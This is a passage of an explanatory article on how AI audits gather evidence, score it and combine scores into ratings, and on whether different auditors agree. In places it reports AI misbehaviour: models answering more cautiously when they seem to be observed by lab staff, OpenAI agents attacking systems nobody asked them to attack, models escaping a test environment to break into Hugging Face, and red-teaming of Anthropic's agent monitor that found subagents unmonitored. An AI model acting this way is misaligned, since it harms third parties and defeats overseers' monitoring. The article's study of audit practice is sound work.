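# Structured audits of AI systems: how they gather evidence, how they score it, and whether different assessors agree

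## What an AI audit is and why agreement between auditors matters

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a finding. The idea comes from fields such as accounting, where an outsider with access to confidential records tells others whether to believe a company's figures. Readers of the finding rarely see the records. They trust it partly because they expect that a second competent auditor, given the same job, would have reached much the same conclusion. AI auditors cannot yet rely on that expectation. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails.

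### The vocabulary, with a housing tool as the example

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University assessed a tool that a public agency was testing to help it allocate housing assistance. They interviewed three people who had designed, built and deployed the tool, one leader, and three staff members who used it. They then graded what they learned against a written table of good practice.

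A simplified version of that tool would rank applicants for a limited number of homes. One criterion, or stated requirement, could be that the agency checks every month whether the ranking has become less accurate. Evidence is anything relevant to the criterion, such as monitoring logs, test results, or an interview with the person who is supposed to read the logs. The auditor compares the evidence with a rubric, which describes in writing what each score means, and gives the criterion a score, such as 2 out of 4. After scoring every criterion, the auditor turns the scores into a rating, which is the overall verdict on the tool.

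*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two narrower activities that contribute to an audit, verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as whether the agency really tested the tool on last year's applications. Evaluation measures or describes a property, such as how often the tool ranks a family in urgent need too low. An evaluation may produce only a number. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares that number with a criterion and reports the result.

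Kim and colleagues treat an AI audit as one large component of assurance. They borrow the distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and an assurance engagement also examines the processes that produced them. An AI audit looks at a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. Assurance also covers how people built the system and continues throughout its life. Audits tend to focus on finding fault, whereas assurance professionals work with the builders to fix problems.

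Other writers draw the line elsewhere or don't draw it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found people using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and the "frontier AI auditing" that Brundage and colleagues propose includes company processes and continuous monitoring, which Kim and colleagues would call assurance. Bogen gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to provoke bad behaviour. Some organisations use it to discover harms nobody had thought of, which requires a wide mix of testers who are free to choose their own approach. Others use it to check whether a known safeguard holds, which requires specialists and a fixed protocol. Two teams could therefore both report that they had "red-teamed" the same system, even though their work can't be sensibly compared.

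### Who audits, and what they audit

Suppose a software firm had built the housing tool and sold it to the agency. The firm could audit its own product, the agency could audit it as the customer, or either could hire a third party independent of both. A developer has full access to the system but also a stake in the result. A customer wants to know whether the tool works but may lack the expertise to find out, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies and governments rely on shared independent assessments. Third parties are more credible but often have too little access to judge the risk.

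Audits also vary in how independent they are. Bogen's scale of independence depends on who chooses the systems to examine, who chooses the questions, and who decides what the public can read. If a developer hires an outside auditor but keeps those decisions for itself, the audit is less independent than the term "third party" suggests.

One recent proposal tries to combine deep access with independence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to the Friday staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost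 their friends.

Audits also differ in what they examine, which can be a model (the statistical program that scores housing applicants), a deployed system (the model plus the screens, the data feeds and the caseworkers who act on the list) or an organisation (the agency, with its rules on who may override the list and who is responsible for mistakes). Brundage and colleagues warn against abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, the model might rank applicants very well on test data while caseworkers ignore the ranking because they distrust it. The model would then pass an audit that the deployed system might fail, and both auditors could be right.

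They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much an auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Current practice reaches the first level at best, so even a good audit of a leading developer relies partly on the developer's own account. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

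### From internal frameworks to outside auditors

In 2020 Raji and colleagues published an end-to-end framework for organisations that wanted to audit their own AI systems during development. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring outside audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, its scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. As late as July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* described the assurance field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc.

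In 2026 audits became central to AI policy, and attention shifted from ordinary business tools to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and several dozen co-authors published their proposal in January. In July Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of frontier developers. Amodei's essay followed in September, prompted partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Days later, OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement for the first time (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). By the end of that month, six AI companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety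 Accord*). California has meanwhile created a registry of AI auditors and barred anyone outside it from selling audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Companies are therefore about to commission many audits before anyone has settled what two auditors of the same company should have in common.

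### Agreeing, repeating and being right

Three properties of a score are easy to confuse. Inter-rater reliability is how far different assessors give the same scores to the same thing. If two auditors read the same folder on the housing tool and one scores its monitoring 2 while the other scores it 3, inter-rater reliability on that criterion is imperfect. Some statistics measure this agreement and correct for matches that happen by chance. Repeat reliability is how far the same assessor or procedure gives the same result when run again. It is imperfect if one auditor scores the same folder 2 in March and 3 in June. Validity is how far the score measures what people take it to measure, in this case whether the agency would notice if the tool went wrong.

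Agreement between auditors is necessary but not sufficient for their scores to be valid. If two auditors score the same criterion 1 and 4 on the same evidence, at least one of those scores is wrong, but two matching scores of 4 could also both be wrong.

Work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, shows how two evaluators could agree and both be wrong. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. As Krywko recounts, when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI lab, models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. If two evaluators both introduced themselves as lab staff, they could collect similar cautious answers and both score the model highly for caution. They would agree almost perfectly, and would agree again if they repeated the exercise a week later. But their scores would describe how the model responds to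 lab staff, and it may respond less cautiously to the public. The effects Transluce found were small on average, so the resulting error might be small too, but comparing the evaluators' scores would not reveal an error of any size, because both made the same mistake.

### Four places where two audits can part

Two audits of the same system can end in different ratings because of differences in the scope, the evidence gathered, the scores given, or the rule that combines the scores.

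Scope comes first because everything later depends on it. Bogen distinguishes four levels of scope, from broadest to narrowest: an open-ended search for any harm, a fixed list of harms, a single harm, and a single harm measured against a set benchmark. If one auditor of the housing tool checks only whether it ranks ethnic groups differently, and another starts with whether the agency needed an AI tool at all, it would be odd to call their different results a disagreement, because they have answered different questions.

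Auditors with the same scope can still collect different evidence. Kim and colleagues list "impacted communities" among the groups that an assessor should interview, but none of the seven people they interviewed at the housing agency belonged to that group. An auditor who had also spoken to people waiting for a home might have heard about problems that no designer or caseworker mentioned. One auditor may get internal incident reports while another gets only the public documentation. AI models may also behave differently for different testers.

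The auditor then scores the evidence. In the table that Kim and colleagues use, one criterion is whether the team understood how staff do the job today and how the tool would fit in. A team that has considered this but has not secured the organisation's approval is rated "Basic". A team that has approval but still has some gaps in its knowledge is rated "Intermediate". If the auditor learns that a senior manager sat through a presentation and raised no objection, two careful people with the same notes could disagree about whether that counts as approval.

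Finally, the same evidence and scores can lead to opposite verdicts under different combining rules. If an auditor scores the housing tool 4 for accuracy, 4 for equal treatment and 1 for monitoring, the average is 3, which seems respectable. But under a rule with a gate, a minimum requirement that caps the rating however high the other scores are, the 1 for monitoring could make the whole tool fail.

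The same averaging can hide disagreement. A second auditor who gave 3, 3 and 3 would also average 3, so the two ratings would match even though the auditors disagreed on every criterion. Matching ratings are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they look, and anyone checking should ask for the score on each criterion. A study of agreement may also test only part of the audit. Researchers who give every assessor the same folder fix the scope and evidence in advance, so they learn only about scoring. Even if those assessors agree closely, two firms that each gather their own material could still disagree widely.

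### What depends on agreement

Disagreement between auditors can be harmless or even useful. When the aim is to discover unknown problems, two auditors who find different ones reveal more together than two who find the same ones. Brundage and colleagues count fresh perspectives among the main reasons to bring in outsiders. Disagreement becomes a problem when someone uses an audit's findings as a verdict.

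Agreement between auditors matters most clearly when people use audits to compare systems. If two auditors would typically differ by a point on the same housing tool, and one rates tool A at 3 while the other rates tool B at 2, the gap gives a city almost no reason to choose A over B. Kim and colleagues give comparability across systems as an advantage of a standard procedure over one-off audits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls for a shared basis beneath existing evaluation frameworks so that results from different evaluators are comparable.

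Agreement between auditors matters more when audits can have legal consequences. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law carries civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An audit that reports non-compliance would be an obvious starting point for an enforcement case. Audits may also help the audited company. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to use them as evidence in court, and customers to use them to show that they took reasonable care. A court would want to know whether another auditor would have reached the same conclusion. Auditors could themselves be liable for false assurance, so one commenter quoted in the NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, a US government report, wanted AI audits kept as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Auditors would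 probably agree more easily on such questions, but the questions are also narrower, and Bogen cautions against sacrificing broader inquiry for specificity.

Disagreement between auditors can also be unfair to whoever fails. An agency that shelves its housing tool after a bad rating has lost money and time, and applicants may have lost a better system than the one they are left with. If another auditor would have passed the tool, the outcome depended on who got the job. Companies that can choose their auditor can also exploit this variation by hiring the most lenient one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's answer to this "evaluator shopping" is a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. Assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor, but its result could still depend on which auditor it was assigned.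 Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication. This helps when the auditor has misread the evidence, but does little for a company whose auditor read it correctly and scored it more strictly than another would.

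## The steps of an audit, from context to report

Two auditors have fewer opportunities to disagree if they follow the same written instructions on whom to interview, what to collect and how to score it. Kim and colleagues have published their interview questions, scoring table and template for the final report, so their framework is convenient to follow from beginning to end.

### From named people to a rating

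The auditor first identifies who fills each of six roles. Leaders set the organisation's goals, designers turn those goals into a technical problem, and developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers test the system and fit it into existing work, end-users act on its output, and impacted communities are the people the system affects and their advocates. One person can hold several roles, as three people at the housing agency did.

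The auditor then interviews each person about the stages of the system's life. The first stage is the value proposition, which covers what problem the system should solve and whether AI would improve on the status quo. The later stages are problem formulation, data collection and processing, statistical modelling, testing, deployment and monitoring. A grid of roles against stages helps the auditor decide which stages to focus on with each person, so a developer might get more questions about modelling than a caseworker would.

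Some audits start later. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for an expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, applies to systems that already exist. The auditor begins with a fact sheet about the model, then maps the surrounding system and the likely sources of bias, tests for bias, and writes a report. Galdon Clavell concedes that such an audit does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist at all. Kim and colleagues want an outsider to raise that question early, while the project is still easy to drop.

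Alongside the interviews, the auditor collects artefacts, including the data, source code, models and any documentation. The auditor scores process and outcomes separately, using the interviews for process (how the team did its work) and the artefacts for outcomes (what the work produced). The scoring table, or "maturity matrix", has four levels: Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) and Industry-Leading (4).

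In the row on monitoring, a team's process is Lagging if the team "has not thought about how the AI system will be monitored". It is Basic if the team has thought about monitoring but missed a critical aspect, Intermediate if it has considered all the critical aspects, and Industry-Leading if it also plans regular interviews with users and affected people. For outcomes, the levels run from having no monitoring system to having one whose alerts staff use regularly. The housing agency could therefore score 3 on process for a thorough plan and 1 on outcomes for never having carried it out. The row gives examples of critical aspects, such as data quality, but no complete list, so two auditors could disagree about whether a missing item was critical.

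The auditor turns these scores into one of four ratings:

1. The auditor did not have enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The auditor first rates each stage of the system's life. If lack of access prevents the auditor from scoring any item, the stage gets a 1. If any item is Lagging, the stage gets a 2. If the lowest score is Basic, it gets a 3, and if every item is Intermediate or better, it gets a 4. The whole system then takes the rating of its lowest-rated stage.

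The report template lists 41 items, each with a process score and an outcome score. A single Lagging among those 82 scores limits the system's rating to 2 or below, so two auditors could agree on 81 scores and still issue different ratings because of the last one. But a disagreement over whether an item is Intermediate or Industry-Leading cannot change the rating.

### Two pilots and six experts

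Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a private firm had already shut down. They interviewed four people there. The second was the housing tool, which was still in testing, and for which they interviewed seven people. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

The interviewees did describe problems. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came from the "aggressiveness" of a business that wanted to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer described "building something that no one was asking for", because the team had not properly consulted its intended users. At the housing agency, a staff member wanted concrete information about the model's effects on people later in the process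 but had no way to get it.

The pilots provide much less evidence that a second auditor would have reached the same scores. Two members of the research team ran both pilots, and the team used the first to help design the matrix, so only the second tested it on new material. The team collected no data, performance records or documents in either pilot, so it lacked the evidence that the outcome half of the matrix requires. On the most natural reading of the rating rule, both systems would have had to score 1, for inadequate access.

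The team also did not measure the inter-rater reliability of its ratings. Two of the researchers independently labeled the themes in three interview transcripts and reported substantial agreement. But it is easier to agree that an interviewee talked about staff turnover than to agree on whether the resulting gap in knowledge makes a team Basic or Intermediate.

The team also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who disagreed about how likely and how serious errors would be. Two experts, both at financial services companies, did not think the process was prone to errors, and one expected experienced professionals to recover easily from any they made. Three others thought errors could come from gaps in assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements between professionals, or not knowing at the start what information the job would need. They warned that the consequences could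 be "quite severe" for a high-risk system.

All six judged from a presentation of about ten minutes, and the team had found them through its own contacts, so the count of optimists and pessimists means little. The pessimists' worry about inconsistent judgements is more useful than the count, because two teams could test it by scoring the same agency separately.

### What an auditor of a frontier company can see

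One of the six experts thought the framework fitted general-purpose AI less well. Brundage and colleagues propose a broadly similar procedure for frontier developers, in which the auditor agrees the scope and access, gathers and analyses evidence, verifies it, keeps monitoring and reports. But they put more weight on letting someone else check the work. They say auditors should write down their questions, measures and standards for success before seeing any results, which makes it harder to choose a convenient test afterwards. Auditors should also document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat its key steps.

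They propose checking the auditors themselves by measuring inter-rater reliability on the same evidence or, as a harder test, by having a separate auditor redo the whole audit with equivalent access.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how certain an audit's conclusions are, not how well the company performs. An auditor could establish at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The Carnegie Mellon framework instead rates access and quality on one scale, so an excellent system could get a 1 because nobody let the auditor examine it.

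The levels differ mainly in access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines the usual terms for access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal numbers and calculations. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. The table summarises the levels as Brundage and colleagues describe them, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

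| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion the auditor could draw | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of the model, with some safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements by the company | Three weeks of tests produced no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
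| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this product | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; any process or decision; continuing access to internal safety communications | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
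| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; the computing hardware; company sites at short notice | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An auditor working at AAL-1 can read the company's rules for releasing a model, but checking whether staff followed them requires AAL-2. Two careful auditors could therefore give opposite impressions of the same company only because one worked at a higher level.

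In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practicable by the middle of the year. Assessors then got deeper access, but for much shorter periods, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In March, one staff member from METR, which evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left subagents' activity unmonitored.

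In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluators had planned for two days. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. This cost about $400,000, and the agents were often unreliable. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

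Both teams saw things that no black-box test could have shown. But each looked at a narrow question for a few days or weeks, while AAL-2 requires months of work across several departments.

### What each source of evidence can show

Documents are good evidence of what an organisation has promised or decided, but weak evidence of what its staff do. They are still worth listing, and Galdon Clavell has the auditor record whether each expected document, such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement, is available, unavailable or not applicable, with a reason for any that is missing. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks that management processes exist but not whether the staff involved understand what they are managing. The housing agency could therefore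 have every expected document, including a good policy on overriding the ranking, while its caseworkers don't know what a wrong ranking looks like.

Sometimes the organisation doesn't have the documents auditors request. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how auditors examine the connections between parts of AI systems, cites an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

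Interviews can show how people make decisions when the policy is vague or inconvenient, but they depend on memory and on who is still around. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and a staff member who used it told Kim and colleagues that work from long ago "felt a little messy" in their mind. The same person was not sure they had helped, because the questions were so far from their usual way of thinking, and suspected that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. An auditor who wants to hear from applicants will probably need to write different questions for them.

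Tests show how a system behaves on the inputs and in the set-up that were tested. Auditors often claim more than that. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* found that many audits made an abstraction error by treating a model's performance as the whole system's. One claimed to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model detects.

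Code shows what a program would do under given conditions. Sometimes this is enough to answer an auditor's question. For example, a routine that no other part of the program calls will never run. For most questions, though, an auditor also needs logs to see what the program actually did, and logs contain only what someone set the system up to record. Before METR found the bug at Anthropic, an auditor could have searched the monitoring records for misbehaviour by subagents, found nothing, and been wrongly reassured.

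User reports are the best evidence of what a system is like to use, but they are much less reliable about how it works inside, even when the users have spent weeks with it.

### When the evidence conflicts

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and run for about a month on the workplace chat of nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how it had changed. The researchers collected claims about Lita, some drawn from that account, and compared them with users' ratings, the source code and the complete log of what Lita had written to memory. For each claim, they worked out what would establish it and where to look, then marked it supported, contradicted or unresolved.

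The sources agreed in some places. Users rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the available range, and according to the logs it had kept all 253 stored facts and retrieved 39 of them more than once. Users also agreed that Lita was sensitive to sound, and words about sound appeared in 18% of the messages it started, compared with 3.5% of the messages users wrote.

Users rated Lita at the midpoint for understanding their interests, but the store of habits that was supposed to support this understanding had discarded 73.6% of its 402 observations. The system was designed to merge similar observations and raise its confidence rating for them each time. To decide whether two observations were similar, it split each one into words at the spaces and checked for at least three words in common. The observations were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the test could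 never succeed and the system merged no pairs during the whole month.

The same fault stopped Lita from building up an account of its own growth. The users were more sceptical about this growth, and only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing through its conversations.

From a survey alone, the companion would have seemed to have a decent memory and a passable understanding of its users. Reading the code could have revealed the fault, but not that users gave the system some credit anyway. Even the builders, who wrote the survey's statements about Lita from its stored account, didn't discover until four months later that the account had never accumulated.

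User ratings and logs conflicted over whether Lita understood its users, so Ikeda and Ishikawa split the claim. They marked the designed mechanism as contradicted, because it never ran. They left open whether Lita understood its users in some other way, because the quarter of observations that survived still fed into its replies. This seems better than averaging the ratings with the logs or choosing one over the other, since they were evidence about different things.

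The study is small, and the users were the builders' colleagues. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each person's rating with that person's log. Their explanation is that users who see a few successful memories also give credit to processes they can't see. They say clearly that they argued for this but did not measure it.

Full access did not remove the need for judgement either. The researchers wanted to know how many entries in Lita's account of itself a working program would have merged, so they had an AI model judge whether pairs of entries were redundant. Two team members then independently labelled 100 of the pairs and agreed on 58. Their kappa was 0.02, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The estimated share of entries that would have been merged ranged from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, depending on whose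 judgement the researchers used.

Yet one of those two people had separately sorted seven statements about Lita into two groups, and the groups matched the first author's exactly. Checking whether the original program had merged anything required no judgement, because the log showed zero merges. Auditors with the same access should easily agree on a finding like that, but they could disagree badly about redundancy. A report that presented both findings with equal confidence would hide this difference.

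Using several sources of evidence is better than using one only if the sources can fail independently. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026), which is about grading engineering students, warns that six kinds of evidence may not be six independent checks, because a student can use AI to help with the code, the journal, the reflections and the prepared explanations. Something similar could happen at a company where one compliance team writes the policy, fills in the questionnaire and briefs the staff before their interviews. The paper suggests looking for combinations that should not occur, such as a polished product with little trace of development, or a claim of testing with no test records.

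*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that audit other agents. If both run on the same underlying model, their agreement counts as "one opinion, not two". The paper also dismisses audits based on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence", which is too strong as a general rule. Lita's builders kept the logs that exposed their own mistake, and records that reflect badly on the people who kept them are usually believable. Auditors have more reason to doubt logs that make their keepers look good.

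An auditor can sometimes resolve conflicting evidence by producing new evidence. If a developer's figures indicate that its monitors cover nearly all agent activity but an engineer doubts it, the auditor could send test traffic through the live system to see whether the monitors detect it, as Charnock and colleagues suggest.

Missing evidence is harder to deal with, and published procedures treat it in different ways. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) presents a method for auditing AI built into phones and computers, in which a safeguard that exists only in a policy statement scores at most 1 out of 3. Under this method, auditors need positive evidence to conclude that a safeguard is absent, and they give missing evidence a separate mark. Kim and colleagues would give the whole system a 1 for inadequate access. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count a refusal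 of access against the company unless it has a good reason.

Suppose the housing agency refuses to hand over its monitoring logs. Depending on the procedure, the auditor would leave the question open, decline to judge the whole system, or hold the refusal against the agency, so three auditors with the same evidence could publish three different findings. Holding the missing logs against the agency seems fair if it deliberately withheld them, but harsh if it never had them because its supplier kept them. The auditor should at least record why the logs are missing.

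### What audit cards ask auditors to disclose

Readers can allow for such differences only if the auditor discloses them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, and what access, time and computing power they had. It also covers integrity (how the auditors were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest) and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Throughout the summary, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of their findings.

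The team drew up this list from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with ten experts. They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if the report omitted it, 1 for minimal detail and 2 for a full account. The reports scored reasonably well on what the evaluators had examined (an average of 1.25) and how they examined it (1.15), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15). Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave any information about their background.

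These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report would earn full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The sample also mixes outside evaluations with developers' papers about their own models, where nobody may have thought to explain how the evaluators were chosen. But all seven reports from outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, scored zero for integrity. The three reports that earned any credit for integrity all came from developers, and even they mostly described arrangements with people hired as a human comparison group.

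Official guidance gave evaluators little reason to disclose more. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked, eight called for disclosure about integrity and only two for disclosure about access. The reports all predate the 2026 surge of interest in audits, so practice may have improved since. Brundage and colleagues cite a newer voluntary standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

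The missing details about access matter most when two reports disagree. One auditor might find the housing tool's monitoring adequate while another finds it poor. If the first read the monitoring plan and the second checked whether anyone had responded to the alerts, their findings may not conflict. A reader who doesn't know this would attribute the difference to the tool or to the auditors' standards. The Carnegie Mellon report template would help because it includes a list of everyone the auditor interviewed and every artefact they reviewed. It also includes a statement that the auditors must be independent, but has no space to record who chose or paid them.

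None of the 20 reports set out what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model or a change in how people use it. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about a developer's internal monitoring can go out of date especially fast, because developers change these systems continuously. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If the housing agency retrained its model in March, a rating from February would not count until an auditor had looked at the new version.

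## How evidence becomes a score and an overall rating

Written rules can fully specify how an auditor combines scores into a rating, so two auditors with identical scores must issue the same rating. But the choice of rules can affect the rating as much as the evidence does.

### Anchors and ordinal scales

A rubric usually gives each score a short description, known as an anchor. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) sets out a rubric for 62 controls, which are safeguards against attacks on an AI system. One control limits how often people can query the system. A score of 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to conditions. An assessor who finds a fixed limit in the configuration file can score it 1 without having to judge how good a fixed limit is.

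Anchors help less when they are vague. In the same rubric, testing for bias scores 1 if it is "ad hoc" and 2 if it is periodic. Two assessors who know that a team tested for bias in March, April and September could reasonably disagree about which score to give.

These scales are ordinal, so a limit that scores 3 is better than one that scores 2, but the anchors don't specify how much better. Going from no limit to a fixed limit may well prevent far more abuse than going from separate limits to adaptive ones, but averaging the scores treats every step as equal.

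Suppose system A scores 0 for query limits and 3 for access control, while system B scores 1 for both. A averages 1.5 and B averages 1, so A looks better. If the anchors are renumbered from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 2, 2.5 and 3, A still averages 1.5 but B averages 2, so B looks better, even though the evidence and the order of the anchors haven't changed. Comparing the systems' lowest scores or their highest scores avoids this problem, because A's lowest score is below B's and A's highest is above B's under any numbering that preserves the order.

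Using the minimum or maximum score as the overall rating instead assumes that a 2 on one criterion is about as good as a 2 on another. If a rubric has harsher anchors for monitoring than for documentation, monitoring will tend to get the lowest score and so determine the rating when the minimum is used.

Huang and colleagues add their ordinal results into a total, but they call it a heuristic summary, not a calibrated estimate of real-world risk. They rely mainly on the number of results at each level, which doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced.

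### Four ways to combine scores

The housing tool described earlier scored 4 for accuracy, 4 for equal treatment and 1 for monitoring, on a scale from 1 to 4. Its overall rating depends heavily on the rule used to combine these scores.

| Rule | How it works | Rating of the housing tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Average the scores, counting important criteria more | 2.5, if monitoring counts double | Strong scores can hide a dangerous weakness |
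| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 1 | Improving anything except the weakest item has no effect |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 4 | One strong score hides every weakness |
| Gate | Calculate a rating by another rule, then cap it if a chosen criterion scores too low | 2, if the weighted mean applies and a monitoring score below 2 caps the rating at 2 | A great deal depends on the threshold |

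Taking the maximum makes sense when any one of several safeguards would be enough, though it looks absurd in this example. If the housing agency could catch ranking errors through either automatic alerts or a monthly manual check, an auditor might reasonably count only the better of the two. A minimum makes sense when every part has to work, such as when even excellent alerts are useless unless someone reads them.

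*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reviews software engineering precedents for combining scores by mean and by minimum. The OpenSSF Scorecard, which checks the security of open-source projects, averages its checks, giving more weight to the riskier ones. The ML Test Score, for machine-learning systems, takes the lowest of its four section scores so that a team can't neglect any section.

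Whether the maximum is the cautious choice also depends on the direction of the scale. It is cautious if high numbers mean high risk, because the maximum is then the worst result.

The rule also determines how much a disagreement between auditors matters. If two auditors differ by one point on one of 20 equally weighted criteria, their averages differ by only 0.05. If the overall rating is the lowest score, the same disagreement usually has no effect, but it can change the rating by a whole point if it concerns the weakest criterion. With a gate, a disagreement matters only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but it can then change the rating substantially.

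### Mandatory and compensating controls

Huang and colleagues use a minimum and a maximum in the same formula. They start from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and of mitigations against them. For each mitigation, they list mandatory controls, which must all be in place, and compensating controls, any one of which will do. If *A* is the set of mandatory controls, *B* is the set of compensating controls and *s* is the score of a control, the strength of the mitigation is

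$$\min\left(\min_{c \in A} s_c,\ \max_{c \in B} s_c\right)$$

In words, the strength is the lower of the weakest mandatory control and the strongest compensating control.

Suppose the mandatory controls score 2 and 1 and the compensating controls score 0 and 3. The weakest mandatory control scores 1 and the strongest compensating control scores 3, so the mitigation has a strength of 1. The team could raise this strength by improving the mandatory control that scored 1, but not by improving the compensating controls.

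The researchers also tried a strict variant, which treats every control as mandatory and gives the example a 0, and a permissive variant, which treats every control as a substitute for the others and gives it a 3. Two auditors could agree on all four scores and still place the mitigation at opposite ends of the scale if they used different variants.

The next step is to rate each attack's feasibility from 0 to 3, where 3 is the worst. "Core" mitigations block the attack directly, and optional ones add extra protection. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, the attack's feasibility is 3. An attack gets a 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

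Huang and colleagues then multiply each attack's feasibility by its impact and add up the results. They set impact to 2 for every attack because they couldn't tell from public code how anyone was using the software. With 54 attack techniques, the worst possible total is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

They applied this to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the totals as if each project had the best possible scores on a set of up to eight controls. Lower totals are better.

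| Project | Standard rule, before and after | Permissive variant, before and after | Strict variant, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 → 184 | 192 → 172 | 324 → 324 |
| vLLM | 232 → 210 | 230 → 200 | 324 → 324 |
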